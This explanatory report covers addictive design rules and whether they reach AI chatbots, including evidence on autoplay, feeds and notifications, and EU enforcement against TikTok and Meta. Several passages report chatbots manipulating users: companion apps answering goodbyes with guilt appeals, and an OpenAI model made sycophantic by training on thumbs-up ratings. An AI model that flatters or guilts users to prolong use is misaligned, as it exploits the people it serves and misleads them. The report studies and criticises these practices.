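# Rules Against Addictive Design and Whether They Can Reach AI Chatbots

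## What counts as an engagement-maximizing feature, and what is its counterpart in a chatbot?

An engagement-maximizing feature makes people use an online service more than they otherwise would. The best-known example is infinite scroll, which loads new posts before the reader reaches the bottom of the page. Others include autoplay, which starts the next video when one ends; push notifications; and streaks, which count how many days in a row someone has opened an app. By 2024, a European Parliament committee had voted for new rules to prohibit such designs, and a White House task force had called for fewer features that encourage excessive use by young people (*The Engagement-Prolonging Designs Teens Encounter on Very Large Online Platforms*, 2024).

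Chatbots, programs that converse in ordinary language, complicate the subject because they have no feed to scroll, and often the conversation itself keeps people using them. Some are general-purpose assistants, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which some people also use for companionship. Others are companion apps, such as Replika, which are meant to sustain an ongoing personal relationship with the user.

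### Dark patterns and addictive design

A dark pattern, also called deceptive design, is an interface design that distorts a particular decision by deceiving or manipulating people into a choice they would not otherwise make. A familiar example is a cookie banner that lets people accept everything with one click but makes them click several times to refuse.

Addictive design is design that is intended or likely to cause compulsive or excessive use. The term is a label from law and policy, not a medical diagnosis. Autoplay, which starts the next episode automatically, fits the definition of addictive design but doesn't fit that of a dark pattern very well, because it doesn't mislead the viewer.

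Some designs are both manipulative and engagement-maximizing. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) describes companion apps that answer a user's goodbye with lines such as "I exist solely for you," which use guilt to reverse the decision to leave and also prolong the session. *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots* (Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria, 2026), a Center for Democracy & Technology report, cites a finding that companion chatbots responded to 37 percent of attempted goodbyes by appealing to guilt or fear of missing out.

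Writers disagree about whether addictive designs are a kind of dark pattern. *Dark Patterns and Addictive Designs* treats them as a subset because they too manipulate attention. *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026), by EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, describes the two separately. Keeping the terms separate is legally safer, because a law that covers only designs that distort a particular decision may not cover autoplay. When the next episode starts automatically, the viewer makes no identifiable decision.

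Even people who study engagement-maximizing features closely can disagree about what counts as one. In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) recorded scripted sessions with five widely used companion apps, and pairs of researchers then marked up the recordings independently. The pairs disagreed about 12 percent of the possible dark patterns that fitted none of their established categories, twice their average rate of disagreement. Part of the dispute was over degree, such as when a reward for inviting a friend stops being ordinary marketing.

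### How a company optimizes for engagement

Engagement optimization means choosing designs, rankings or model versions by how much they increase use. Common measures of use are total time spent, session length, messages sent, and how many people use the product each day, week or month. Another is retention, the share of users who are still using a product after a set period. If 1,000 people install an app on 1 March and 200 of them are still using it on 31 March, its 30-day retention is 20 percent.

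Session length and long-term retention can diverge. According to *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, many companion apps have session lengths that rival those of games but lose a large share of their users over the long run. A company in that position needs users to return the next month much more than it needs longer sessions.

The usual tool is the A/B test. The company randomly splits some of its users into two groups, gives one the current version and the other a changed version, and compares the results. If the changed version does better, the company gives it to everyone and starts the next test. Nobody has to understand why a version did better, so a company can end up with a manipulative design that no employee proposed.

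*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees to describe how the company chose an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In spring 2025, engineers built many candidates and narrowed them to a handful that scored best on intelligence and safety. In A/B tests, users preferred the answers of one candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return daily when using it. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations and validated users too much. OpenAI released it anyway on 25 April, but began withdrawing it within days, after users complained of absurd flattery.

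OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) confirms most of this, including the company's decision to put the test results above the doubts of expert testers. It is vaguer about what the tests measured, listing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". The detail about daily return visits comes from four unnamed employees.

User behaviour can shape a chatbot before the A/B test, while the model is still being trained. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, then train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score can combine many signals, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For the April update,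 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. People tend to click thumbs-up on agreement, so the model learned to agree. A developer could also score an answer without user ratings, by how long the conversation continued afterwards.

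In principle, training is a much stronger pressure than A/B testing. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, points out that an A/B test yields only one bit of information per proposed update, whether to ship it, and its author doubted that such tests had done much to shape models so far. The case of HH, a flattering model, partly answers that doubt, because training had already produced the model and one bit was enough to release it to ChatGPT's users.

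### The familiar features and their counterparts

The table pairs common features of feeds and games with their closest chatbot equivalents. The last column matters for regulation because a language model, unlike ordinary app code, does not always do the same thing.

| Familiar feature | Nearest chatbot counterpart | What produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications | Unprompted messages in a character's name | App code sets the timing; a model or template supplies the words |
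| Autoplay, infinite scroll | Follow-up questions, offers and teasers at the end of a reply | Mostly the model |
| Streaks, badges | Log-in rewards, relationship levels | App code |
| Personalized feed | Memory of earlier conversations | App code stores it; the model writes with it |
| Likes and comments from other people | None in a private chat | Not applicable |

Notifications carry over to chatbots almost unchanged. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues examined nudged users to come back regularly, some with daily rewards and others with notifications or messages in which a character expressed worry about the user's absence. Two of the apps, Linky and Paradot, gave users virtual currency for turning notifications on. Linky also sent many unsolicited messages, and it was not always clear whether a person or an AI character had written them.

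Streaks also appear in chatbots. Replika rewards users for logging in every day for a week. Replika, Linky and Paradot also assign a level to the user's "relationship" with a character, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy", where a game might award a badge.

The match with autoplay is looser. Joshi and colleagues observe that ChatGPT and Claude frequently end a reply with a follow-up question or a suggested next step, and that teasers have recently appeared too ("If you want, I'll tell you what it is"). They compare these endings to infinite scroll but grant that they are less passive. Autoplay works on a person who does nothing, whereas a chat stops when the user stops typing. A closing question can also be exactly what the user needs, as when an assistant asks which country's tax rules apply. An engineer can switch off autoplay in one place, but removing only the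 follow-up questions meant to prolong the chat requires someone to judge what each question is for. It is also unclear how much these endings prolong use, because Joshi and colleagues drew their 37 patterns from a review of earlier research, illustrated them with examples, and did not measure how common or effective each one is.

Memory is a chatbot's closest counterpart to a personalized feed, because both use a person's history to determine what comes next. But a feed selects from other people's posts, while a chatbot with memory writes something new for one reader. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) calls memory of the individual user critical for a companion and optional for a tool. A ban on such memory would therefore make an assistant less convenient, but a companion app could not work without it. Memory may also make flattery worse. OpenAI had seen this in some cases but had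 no evidence of a broad effect.

Some engagement-maximizing features of social media have no counterpart in a chatbot, and vice versa. A private chat has no audience, so it lacks the likes and comments that draw people back to social media, although Linky has added leaderboards of its heaviest users. A feed can show people opinions they already hold but cannot reply to them, which is one reason Joshi and colleagues class sycophancy as a new pattern. Pleading with the user to stay is an older tactic. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) proposes the name "relationship-based deceptive patterns" for designs that exploit the human impulse to build and tend relationships, and notes that interfaces had them long before AI companions. Generative AI made them far more potent because the appeal can now respond to what the user has just said.

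A chatbot's engagement-maximizing features can be in the app's interface or in the model's own words. Rauh and colleagues give a rough idea of the split for one ingredient, anthropomorphism, meaning the presentation of software as if it were human. Of 171 instances, they traced 67 to the interface and 84 to text or other content that the model generated, and could not assign the remaining 20. Their sessions were short and showed only what a new user meets, so the balance may shift with longer use. About half of what they found was in material that the software composes afresh for each person, which makes it hard to inspect. In *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* (2026), Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, notes that outsiders can study a social media algorithm by collecting what it shows, at least for public profiles, while only the user and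 the company can see a chat. Anyone who installs Replika can find its streak counter, but finding a habit of flattery takes a large sample of other people's conversations.

### Why companies want engagement

A companion app sells the relationship, so it makes money quite directly from attachment: someone who misses a character may pay to keep talking. All five apps in the audit by Rauh and colleagues sold subscriptions and used in-app currencies, and one, HiWaifu, played a full-screen video ad every time the user opened a chat. Users interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described limits on dialogue, which the paper interprets as a developing way to make money from the interaction itself.

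Companies that make general-purpose assistants have more mixed incentives. OpenAI earns money from consumer subscriptions, business customers, developers who pay by usage and, since early 2026, advertising. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, from October 2026, puts ChatGPT's audience at more than 1.2 billion people a week and its advertising in 89 countries. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by early December, three times the rate reported in August. The December rate follows the Cyber Monday shopping spike and may not last. OpenAI projects about $35 billion in total revenue for 2026, so advertising is still a small but fast-growing part of the business.

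Computing costs weaken the incentive to prolong chats. Every reply uses expensive hardware, and *ChatGPT Shows Ads* compares OpenAI's 2025 revenue of $20 billion with an estimated computing bill of more than $9 billion. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, free users can opt out of advertisements by accepting fewer messages a day, so in effect they get the extra messages in exchange for seeing ads. A flat-fee subscriber who chats for five hours a day costs the company more than one who asks three questions, but pays the same. Subscriptions therefore reward a company for users who keep coming back, but not especially for long sessions. Advertising rewards both, since each extra exchange is another place to show an ad.

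OpenAI says in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." But in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it says that it does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that the product is useful. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that an internal OpenAI memo from October 2025 set a goal of raising daily users by 5 percent before the end of the year. None of this contradicts the 2026 statement, which covers time spent but not retention.

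Anthropic has kept its chatbot, Claude, free of advertising. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that ads would create an incentive to optimize for time spent and return visits, when the most useful exchange might be short. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) relays the same criticism of the ad-funded internet in general. The argument is reasonable, though Anthropic is also a competitor with a product to sell. Claude's replies often end in follow-up questions too, so removing advertising does not remove that feature.

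### Rules on features, objectives and effects

A legislature can restrain these practices through rules on features, objectives or effects. A rule on a feature forbids or limits a named design element or behaviour, such as autoplay or a chatbot's guilt-inducing reply when a user says goodbye. A rule on an objective limits what a company may design, train or select its product to achieve. For example, it might bar a company from choosing a model version because users return to it more often. A rule on an effect applies when a product causes, or is likely to cause, a stated result such as compulsive use.

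Rules on features, objectives and effects would have applied differently to the HH update. A rule on a feature would have covered it only if the rule had listed excessive flattery in advance and defined how much is excessive. Under a rule on an objective, the central evidence would have been OpenAI's test results and its reasons for launching, all held inside the company. A rule on an effect would have required proof of what the model did, or was likely to do, to its users, but OpenAI withdrew the model within days.

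In the policy brief *Digital Fairness Act* (May 2026), Albert, Sax and Helberger discuss what a planned EU consumer law of that name should contain. They argue that existing European rules focus too much on individual consumer decisions and too little on the business model that produces manipulative design. They want a blacklist of specific practices and a ban on design that structurally subjects users to the provider's commercial interests, which comes close to a rule on an objective. They would also reverse the burden of proof, requiring companies to show that their designs do not exploit users, because companies usually hold the evidence.

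## Do addictive design features cause harm, and does removing them help?

Laws against addictive design rest on three claims: a feature makes people use a service more, people do not want the extra use, and the extra use harms their health. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Experiments show fairly well that some features increase use, and that many adults use social media more than they would like. The evidence that the extra use harms health is weaker, and very little of it comes from experiments that changed a single feature.

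### Which features raise use

Autoplay is the clearest case. *An Experimental Study Of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay* (Schaffner et al., 2024) followed 76 American adults who watched Netflix regularly, a randomly chosen half of whom were asked to switch autoplay off for 10 to 17 days. A browser extension checked the setting, and participants provided their Netflix viewing logs. After adjusting for each group's viewing over the previous six months, the people without autoplay watched 21 fewer minutes a day than those who kept it, and their sessions were 17.6 minutes shorter.

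That is a large effect for people who had averaged about 50 minutes a day, but both groups watched more than usual during the study, probably because taking part made them think about Netflix. Switching autoplay off therefore limited an increase rather than pushing daily viewing below its normal level. The log also records what Netflix played, whether or not anyone was watching. Several participants used Netflix to fall asleep, so part of the difference may be episodes that would have played while they slept.

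Ranked feeds also seem to raise use. In a ranked feed, an algorithm chooses and orders the posts, while a chronological feed shows the newest first. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on both platforms.

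On X, switching the algorithm on had a clearer effect on engagement than switching it off. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned 4,965 American users to either a chronological feed or one ranked by the algorithm for about seven weeks in 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, the ranked feed raised a survey-based index of engagement by 0.14 standard deviations, which would move an average user from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Among people already on the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered the index by 0.06 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, and they kept following them after the algorithm was switched off. Gauthier and colleagues use this to explain why the algorithm's political effects persisted.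 It may also explain why switching the algorithm off had only a weak effect on engagement. If so, a rule that switches ranking off would only partly undo its effects.

*WatchLens* (2026) describes an experiment on a video platform built for research. The experiment varied only the recommendations on the page where a video plays, keeping the main feed, the pool of videos and the interface the same. Sessions grew longer when the platform chose those recommendations by similarity, and total watch time rose the most.

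Notifications may draw people to a particular app without increasing their total screen time. *Design-Based Confidence Sequences* (2022) reanalyses a test in which Netflix sent push notifications to some of about 2,000 members for roughly a week. The messages had a strong positive effect on engagement, measured by whether a member played a video for a meaningful amount of time that day. But in *Beyond the Buzz* (2025), a trial with 205 people whose phones logged their behaviour, a week without notifications changed neither screen time nor how often people checked their phones. Both results could be true if a notification that brings someone to Netflix takes that person away from another app.

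### How much of the use is unwanted

People can watch more because of autoplay and still be happy about it. Before the Netflix experiment, 95 percent of participants felt in control of how long they spent on the service. Afterwards, about half of those who had switched autoplay off planned to switch it back on, mostly because it was convenient, and about a third planned to leave it off. But 62 percent of all participants had said at the start that they did not like videos to play automatically, although all of them had autoplay on. Netflix turns it on by default, so having it on is poor evidence that people want it. A ban would still take autoplay away from many people who like it.

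The best estimate of unwanted use comes from an experiment that did not change the apps' features. In *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) draw on a field experiment they ran in 2020 with about 2,000 American adults. An app on each participant's Android phone recorded time spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The economists define addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which using something today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people plan to use less and then fail to. A habit alone can be harmless or even useful, as when someone practises an instrument, so the experiment had to measure the two separately.

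To measure habit, the researchers paid a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Six weeks after the payments stopped, the group was still using the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group, which is a sign of habit.

One experiment measured self-control by giving a randomly chosen group a tool for setting daily limits on their own apps. The limits took effect the next day. Nobody had to use the tool, and a person who always kept to a plan would have had no reason to. Yet 89 percent set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks.

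The researchers then used these results to set the strength of habit and of self-control problems in a mathematical model of social media use. Setting self-control problems to zero in the model reduced time on social media by 31 percent, or 48 minutes a day. The limits had reduced use by less than half that much. That is roughly what we would expect if people underestimate their future use, as these participants did, and so set their limits too loosely.

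Participants varied widely around the average. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of them and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. People can also still value a product they overuse. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year in total, while estimates of the value people get from a single platform range from $50 billion to over $300 billion a year.

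The participants were volunteers, but weighting the sample to resemble the US population made the estimate larger, so relying on volunteers does not seem to have inflated it. The researchers walked participants through setting their limits, which probably increased the tool's effect. The experiment also predates the boom in short-form video. A more serious problem is that the method treats the plan as what a person really wants and the later choice as a lapse. Someone who planned half an hour on Instagram and then happily spent an hour there talking to an old friend would count as having overused it. And because the apps kept their usual design throughout, the experiment cannot show how much of the 48 minutes was due to infinite scroll, autoplay or any other feature, so a legislature cannot use the figure to predict how much time banning one of them would save.

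### What the extra use does to health

Most single-feature experiments provide little evidence about effects on health or well-being. Schaffner and colleagues measured viewing and opinions of autoplay, but not health. Apart from use and what people saw, the main outcomes Guess and colleagues reported were political. Gauthier and colleagues did ask about life satisfaction, and found no significant effect on well-being from switching X's algorithm on or off.

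Notifications are the exception. In *Batching smartphone notifications can improve well-being* (2019), Fitz, Kushlev and colleagues randomly assigned 237 smartphone owners in India to receive notifications as usual, in hourly batches, in three batches a day, or not at all. Over two weeks, people who received three batches a day unlocked their phones about a third less often than those with normal notifications, and reported less stress, better mood and better concentration. Hourly batches had almost no effect. Removing notifications altogether made people more anxious and more afraid of missing out. *Beyond the Buzz* also reports an increase in fear of missing out. None of the schedules changed how much people felt they overused their phones.

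The evidence that three daily batches help is promising but weak. Fitz and colleagues compared dozens of outcomes without correcting for the chance that some would look significant by luck, and they excluded 31 percent of participants for completing too few surveys. They also treated all notifications alike, so messages from friends were delayed as much as notifications meant to draw users back to an app. A law that restricted only the second kind might avoid the anxiety, but neither trial tested that.

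Reducing total use has produced small benefits in experiments. In the 2020 experiment, people paid to cut back for a few weeks scored 0.09 standard deviations higher on an index of well-being, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 54th. Those given the limit-setting tool scored 0.04 higher, which could be chance. Most of the improvement was in concentration and distraction, and neither group showed a significant change in happiness, life satisfaction, depression or anxiety. Allcott and colleagues note that 0.09 is still 25 to 40 percent of the typical effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy.

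*Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports more encouraging results from a German trial. People who used their phones for an hour less each day for a week improved in life satisfaction, depression and anxiety. Four months later, their gains had lasted better than those of people who had given up their phones entirely for the week. However, participants reported their own phone time, and such reports are unreliable.

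Even if less use is healthier, the design features may not cause the harm. *Social Drivers and Algorithmic Mechanisms on Digital Media* criticises the public debate for confusing time spent on social media with the effects of algorithms. It cites Facebook's spread through American colleges between 2004 and 2006, which gave researchers a natural experiment because the site reached different colleges at different times. Starting to use Facebook had a moderate effect on depression and a small one on anxiety disorders, though the site had no significant recommendation algorithm at the time. If the harm came from how students interacted, a ban on today's engagement-maximizing features would leave much of it in place.

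The Netflix and screen-time experiments studied adults, while many of the proposed rules are meant for children. Allcott and colleagues found similar effects in participants under 30. They suggest that children may form habits more easily and notice their own self-control problems less, but may also benefit more from social media, though their data cannot settle either point.

### The dispute over the word "addictive"

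In autumn 2026, the European Commission proposed two laws, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that these are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions, the parts that create legal duties.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology-policy think tank in Washington, rejects the category of addictive design features. In its response to the Digital Fairness Act, ITIF (2026) argues that social media addiction is not a recognised disorder and that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction. It also argues that defining addictive features by "compulsive" or "excessive" use assumes what it should prove, since the same definition might cover books and television.

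ITIF is right that the DSM-5, the standard American manual of mental disorders, has no entry for social media addiction, as Allcott and colleagues acknowledge. The manual does recognise gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction. None of the experiments above tested whether a design feature causes a clinical disorder.

Supporters of regulation can reply that their case does not depend on a diagnosis. Albert and colleagues base theirs on users' autonomy and well-being. In its preliminary findings against TikTok, which the company rejects, the Commission said that constantly rewarding users with new content could push them into "autopilot mode" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Its case against Meta refers to "compulsive use" (Rankin, 2026, *EU accuses Meta of failing to tackle mental health risks*). These claims are about loss of control,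 which people can experience without being ill. Consumer law already forbids some high-pressure selling, whether or not the customer has a disorder.

This reply addresses the missing diagnosis but not the charge of circularity. "Compulsive" is as vague as "excessive" without a way to measure it. Minutes of use are not enough, because a good novel also keeps people up late. Allcott and colleagues suggest a better test: a feature is addictive if people would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and merely engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more time in future. By this test, most novels would be engaging. Some television might be addictive, but that would be a real problem with the television, not a flaw in the test.

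Social media as a whole does badly on this test, since many people chose to limit their own access and would pay to keep doing so. The evidence on individual features is much thinner. Netflix users are divided over autoplay, and none of the experiments above let people choose in advance whether to have infinite scroll. Regulators therefore can't yet show that most of the features they want to restrict are addictive. Techdirt's *The ‘Social Media Addiction’ Narrative May Be More Harmful Than Social Media* (2026) goes further and argues that the label may itself do harm.

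Platforms could fill much of this gap. They already run A/B tests, and they could ask users in advance whether they want a feature, then compare the answers with what those users do. As outside researchers, Schaffner and colleagues had to recruit 76 people and have each request their viewing history from Netflix.

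## What does the EU's Digital Services Act forbid, and how has it been enforced?

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) is the EU's main law on how online platforms operate. It bans deceptive interfaces, requires platforms to protect minors, and requires the largest services to identify and reduce the harm their designs may cause. It does not mention infinite scroll or autoplay, but the European Commission has used the general duty to reduce harm to build cases against addictive design on TikTok, Instagram and Facebook. By early December 2026, it had not announced a final decision in any of them.

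### Who the Act binds, and the penalties

Articles 25 and 28 apply to online platforms, meaning services that store what users post and show it to the public, such as social networks and marketplaces. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover of up to €10 million are exempt. Articles 34, 35 and 38 apply only to "very large" online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission decides which services qualify. It last extended the list in August 2026, adding Reddit and Roblox as platforms and ChatGPT as a search engine, according to *Digital Services Act*, a law professor's guide (Peers, 2026).

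The maximum fine for breaching any of these articles is 6 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover. The Commission supervises the very large services, and national authorities deal with the rest. If a very large service ignores the Commission's decision, it faces further penalties of up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay.

A company can also avoid a fine by promising changes that the Commission then makes binding. If the company breaks the promise, the Commission can treat that as an immediate breach, as the law firm Slaughter and May points out, and would not have to prove the original case.

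### Deceptive interfaces and the protection of minors

Article 25 of the Act bans dark patterns. A platform may not design or operate its interface in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise materially distorts their ability to make free and informed decisions. The article lists some examples on which the Commission may issue guidelines, such as repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made, or making a service harder to leave than to join.

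The ban has a large exception for practices already covered by the General Data Protection Regulation or by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the EU's general law against misleading and aggressive selling. A cookie banner that hides the "refuse" button asks for consent to use personal data, so data protection law governs it. Consumer law governs most tricks that get people to buy or subscribe. In guidance from 2021, the Commission also treated continuing to scroll through a feed as a decision that consumer law protects. On that reading, Article 25 applies to very little. Even without the exception, autoplay would not fit easily under a ban on dark patterns.

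Under Article 28, platforms that minors can use must take appropriate and proportionate measures to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. They also may not show minors advertising based on profiling, which is the automated use of personal data to predict things such as a person's interests. The article does not specify which safety measures to take, so the Commission issued guidelines on 14 July 2025.

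The guidelines, which protect only minors, are closer to a list of forbidden addictive features than anything in the Act itself. They recommend that platforms turn off by default features that may contribute to excessive use, such as streaks, autoplay and push notifications. They also advise against exposing minors to persuasive features aimed mainly at engagement, including infinite scroll. Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a feed, should give more weight to what young users say they want than to what their behaviour suggests. The guidelines are not binding, and a platform can try to show that it protects minors equally well in another way, but the Commission uses them as its benchmark for judging compliance with Article 28.

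### Systemic risks and the choice of feed

Article 34 requires very large services to assess the "systemic risks" that arise from their design and use. They must do so at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include serious harm to people's physical and mental well-being, and services must consider how their recommender systems contribute to them. Article 35 requires services to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks they find.

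Neither article uses the word "addictive". The link to addiction is in recital 83, part of the Act's introductory text, which lists interface design that may stimulate behavioural addictions as one source of risk to well-being. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties.

Articles 34 and 35 resemble a rule on an effect, but they are easier to enforce in one important way. The Commission can establish a breach of Article 34 by showing that a company failed to assess a risk properly, without proving that a feature has harmed anyone. This is a considerable advantage because the evidence that single features damage health is limited. Article 35 is more demanding, because the Commission must show that the company's safeguards are inadequate for the risk. To order a specific redesign, the Commission also needs some reason to think the redesign would work.

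Article 38 requires very large services to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not rely on profiling. A chronological feed of posts from followed accounts would usually qualify. The personalized version can remain the default, so the article helps only people who find the alternative and keep using it.

### TikTok

The Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024. According to Slaughter and May, the investigation covers addictive design, the recommender system's tendency to lead users into "rabbit holes" of similar content, and the risk that children see unsuitable material after misstating their age.

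A much smaller case, over TikTok Lite, ended first. TikTok launched this version of its app in France and Spain in April 2024, with a programme that gave users points for tasks such as watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends. Users could exchange the points for rewards such as gift cards. TikTok had not given the Commission the risk assessment that Article 34 requires before a launch of this kind. On 22 April, the Commission opened proceedings over the programme's possible addictive effect and threatened to suspend it. TikTok suspended it voluntarily two days later. TikTok then committed to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal, and the Commission made these commitments binding on 5 August 2024. The Commission did not fine TikTok or find that it had broken the law.

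In the main case, the European Commission issued preliminary findings against TikTok on 6 February 2026. The findings, announced in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), concern infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the app's highly personalized recommender system. The Commission accuses TikTok of failing to assess properly how these features could harm users, including minors and vulnerable adults, and of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it.

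Both indicators are better evidence of lost control than total viewing time, since few parents or teenagers would plan for an hour of videos at 2 a.m. But they are still indirect, because someone may open TikTok 20 times a day to answer messages from friends. The Commission's announcement gives no figures for either indicator. The Commission drew its wider evidence from TikTok's internal data and documents, TikTok's replies to requests for information, published research, and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction.

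The Commission also rejects TikTok's safeguards in its findings. It considers the screen-time tools so easy to dismiss that they don't help people control their use, and it thinks the parental controls rely too much on parents having the time and skill to set them up. The limit-setting experiment by Allcott and colleagues makes the criticism of the screen-time tools plausible, because limits reduced use when people could not override them in the moment.

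At this stage, the Commission thinks TikTok must change the basic design of its service. It suggests disabling infinite scroll "over time", adding effective screen-time breaks, including at night, and adapting the recommender system. "Over time" could mean phasing infinite scroll out gradually or turning it off after a certain period of use, which would be very different products. Stokel-Walker reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to challenge them by every available means. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for up to $186 billion in revenue in 2025, and a fine of 6 percent of that would be about $11 billion.

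The Commission then issued two more sets of preliminary findings against TikTok. On 24 July, it accused TikTok of failing to ensure safe accounts for minors. The second set, on 6 November, concerned rabbit holes. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the more someone interacts with one kind of video, the more of it the feed recommends, which can be harmful when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The complaint matches two Amnesty International studies. According to Dittmer (2026), in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?*, the studies documented how the feed can draw children who engage with videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal content.

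TikTok had already acknowledged part of this risk. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) examines the company's published risk assessment for 2025, in which TikTok accepts that repeated exposure to similar videos can harm well-being even when each video complies with its rules. But TikTok groups that risk with extended use, social comparison and dangerous challenges, and rates the category as a whole "medium-high" before safeguards and "medium" after them. An outsider cannot tell from these ratings how serious TikTok considers repeated exposure on its own.

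Isola also finds that TikTok's evidence does not match its main safeguard, software that tries to avoid recommending a run of videos on the same troubling theme. TikTok does not disclose how much repetition the software allows. To support the lower risk rating, the company cites the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on topics such as suicide and self-harm. But the software deals with videos that the rules permit, so the number of removals is not evidence that it works. Isola proposes measuring how often, and for how long, users still receive harmful sequences.

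The changes the Commission wants in the rabbit-hole case go deeper than switching off autoplay. According to Chan (2026), in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules*, they include giving more weight to users' explicit preferences, making controls more accessible, and no longer using viewing time to choose recommendations. The last change is close to a rule on an objective, because it would limit what TikTok may optimize its feed for. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, quotes a Commission official calling the investigation "addressing a business model". Officials also told reporters that EU regulators had never before directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system. But even without viewing time, TikTok might get similar results by ranking videos on likes or on how often people return.

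TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate". It can examine the Commission's evidence and reply before any final decision. As of early December 2026, all three sets of findings were still preliminary.

### X and Meta

The Commission's first fine under the Act partly concerned deceptive interface design, not design that keeps people on a service longer. Twitter used to give its blue checkmark to notable accounts whose identity it had verified. After Elon Musk bought the company, which became X, anyone could get the checkmark by paying for a subscription. On 5 December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, finding that the checkmark breached Article 25. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* records this as the first non-compliance decision under the Act. The fine also covered X's inadequate public archive of advertisements and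 its failure to give researchers sufficient access to data.

X is asking the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X in the case. Meanwhile, the Commission has accepted X's plan for complying. According to Chapman (2026) in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, the plan is for the advertising archive and researcher access, so it is not evidence that X has changed the badge.

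The Meta case is closer to TikTok's. The Commission opened it on 16 May 2024 and published preliminary findings on addictive design on 10 July 2026. According to the Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026), Meta disregarded information about minors' use at night and about how optimizing formats such as reels and stories could lead to excessive use. The Commission found that users could easily dismiss even the time-management tools Meta switches on by default for teenagers.

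It wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default, add effective screen-time breaks, and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Changing the default is milder than a ban because people who like autoplay, as many in the Netflix experiment did, could turn it back on.

Some lawyers doubt that the Act supports these demands. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), an essay on the Meta findings, calls their legal basis "contestable" and explains them mainly by their strategic and symbolic value. Article 35 requires effective measures but does not prescribe which ones, so Meta could argue that better time limits would be enough and that the Commission cannot insist on removing infinite scroll. The Commission could answer that Meta has already tried time limits and people dismiss them. A judge can test these arguments only once Meta has a final decision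 to challenge.

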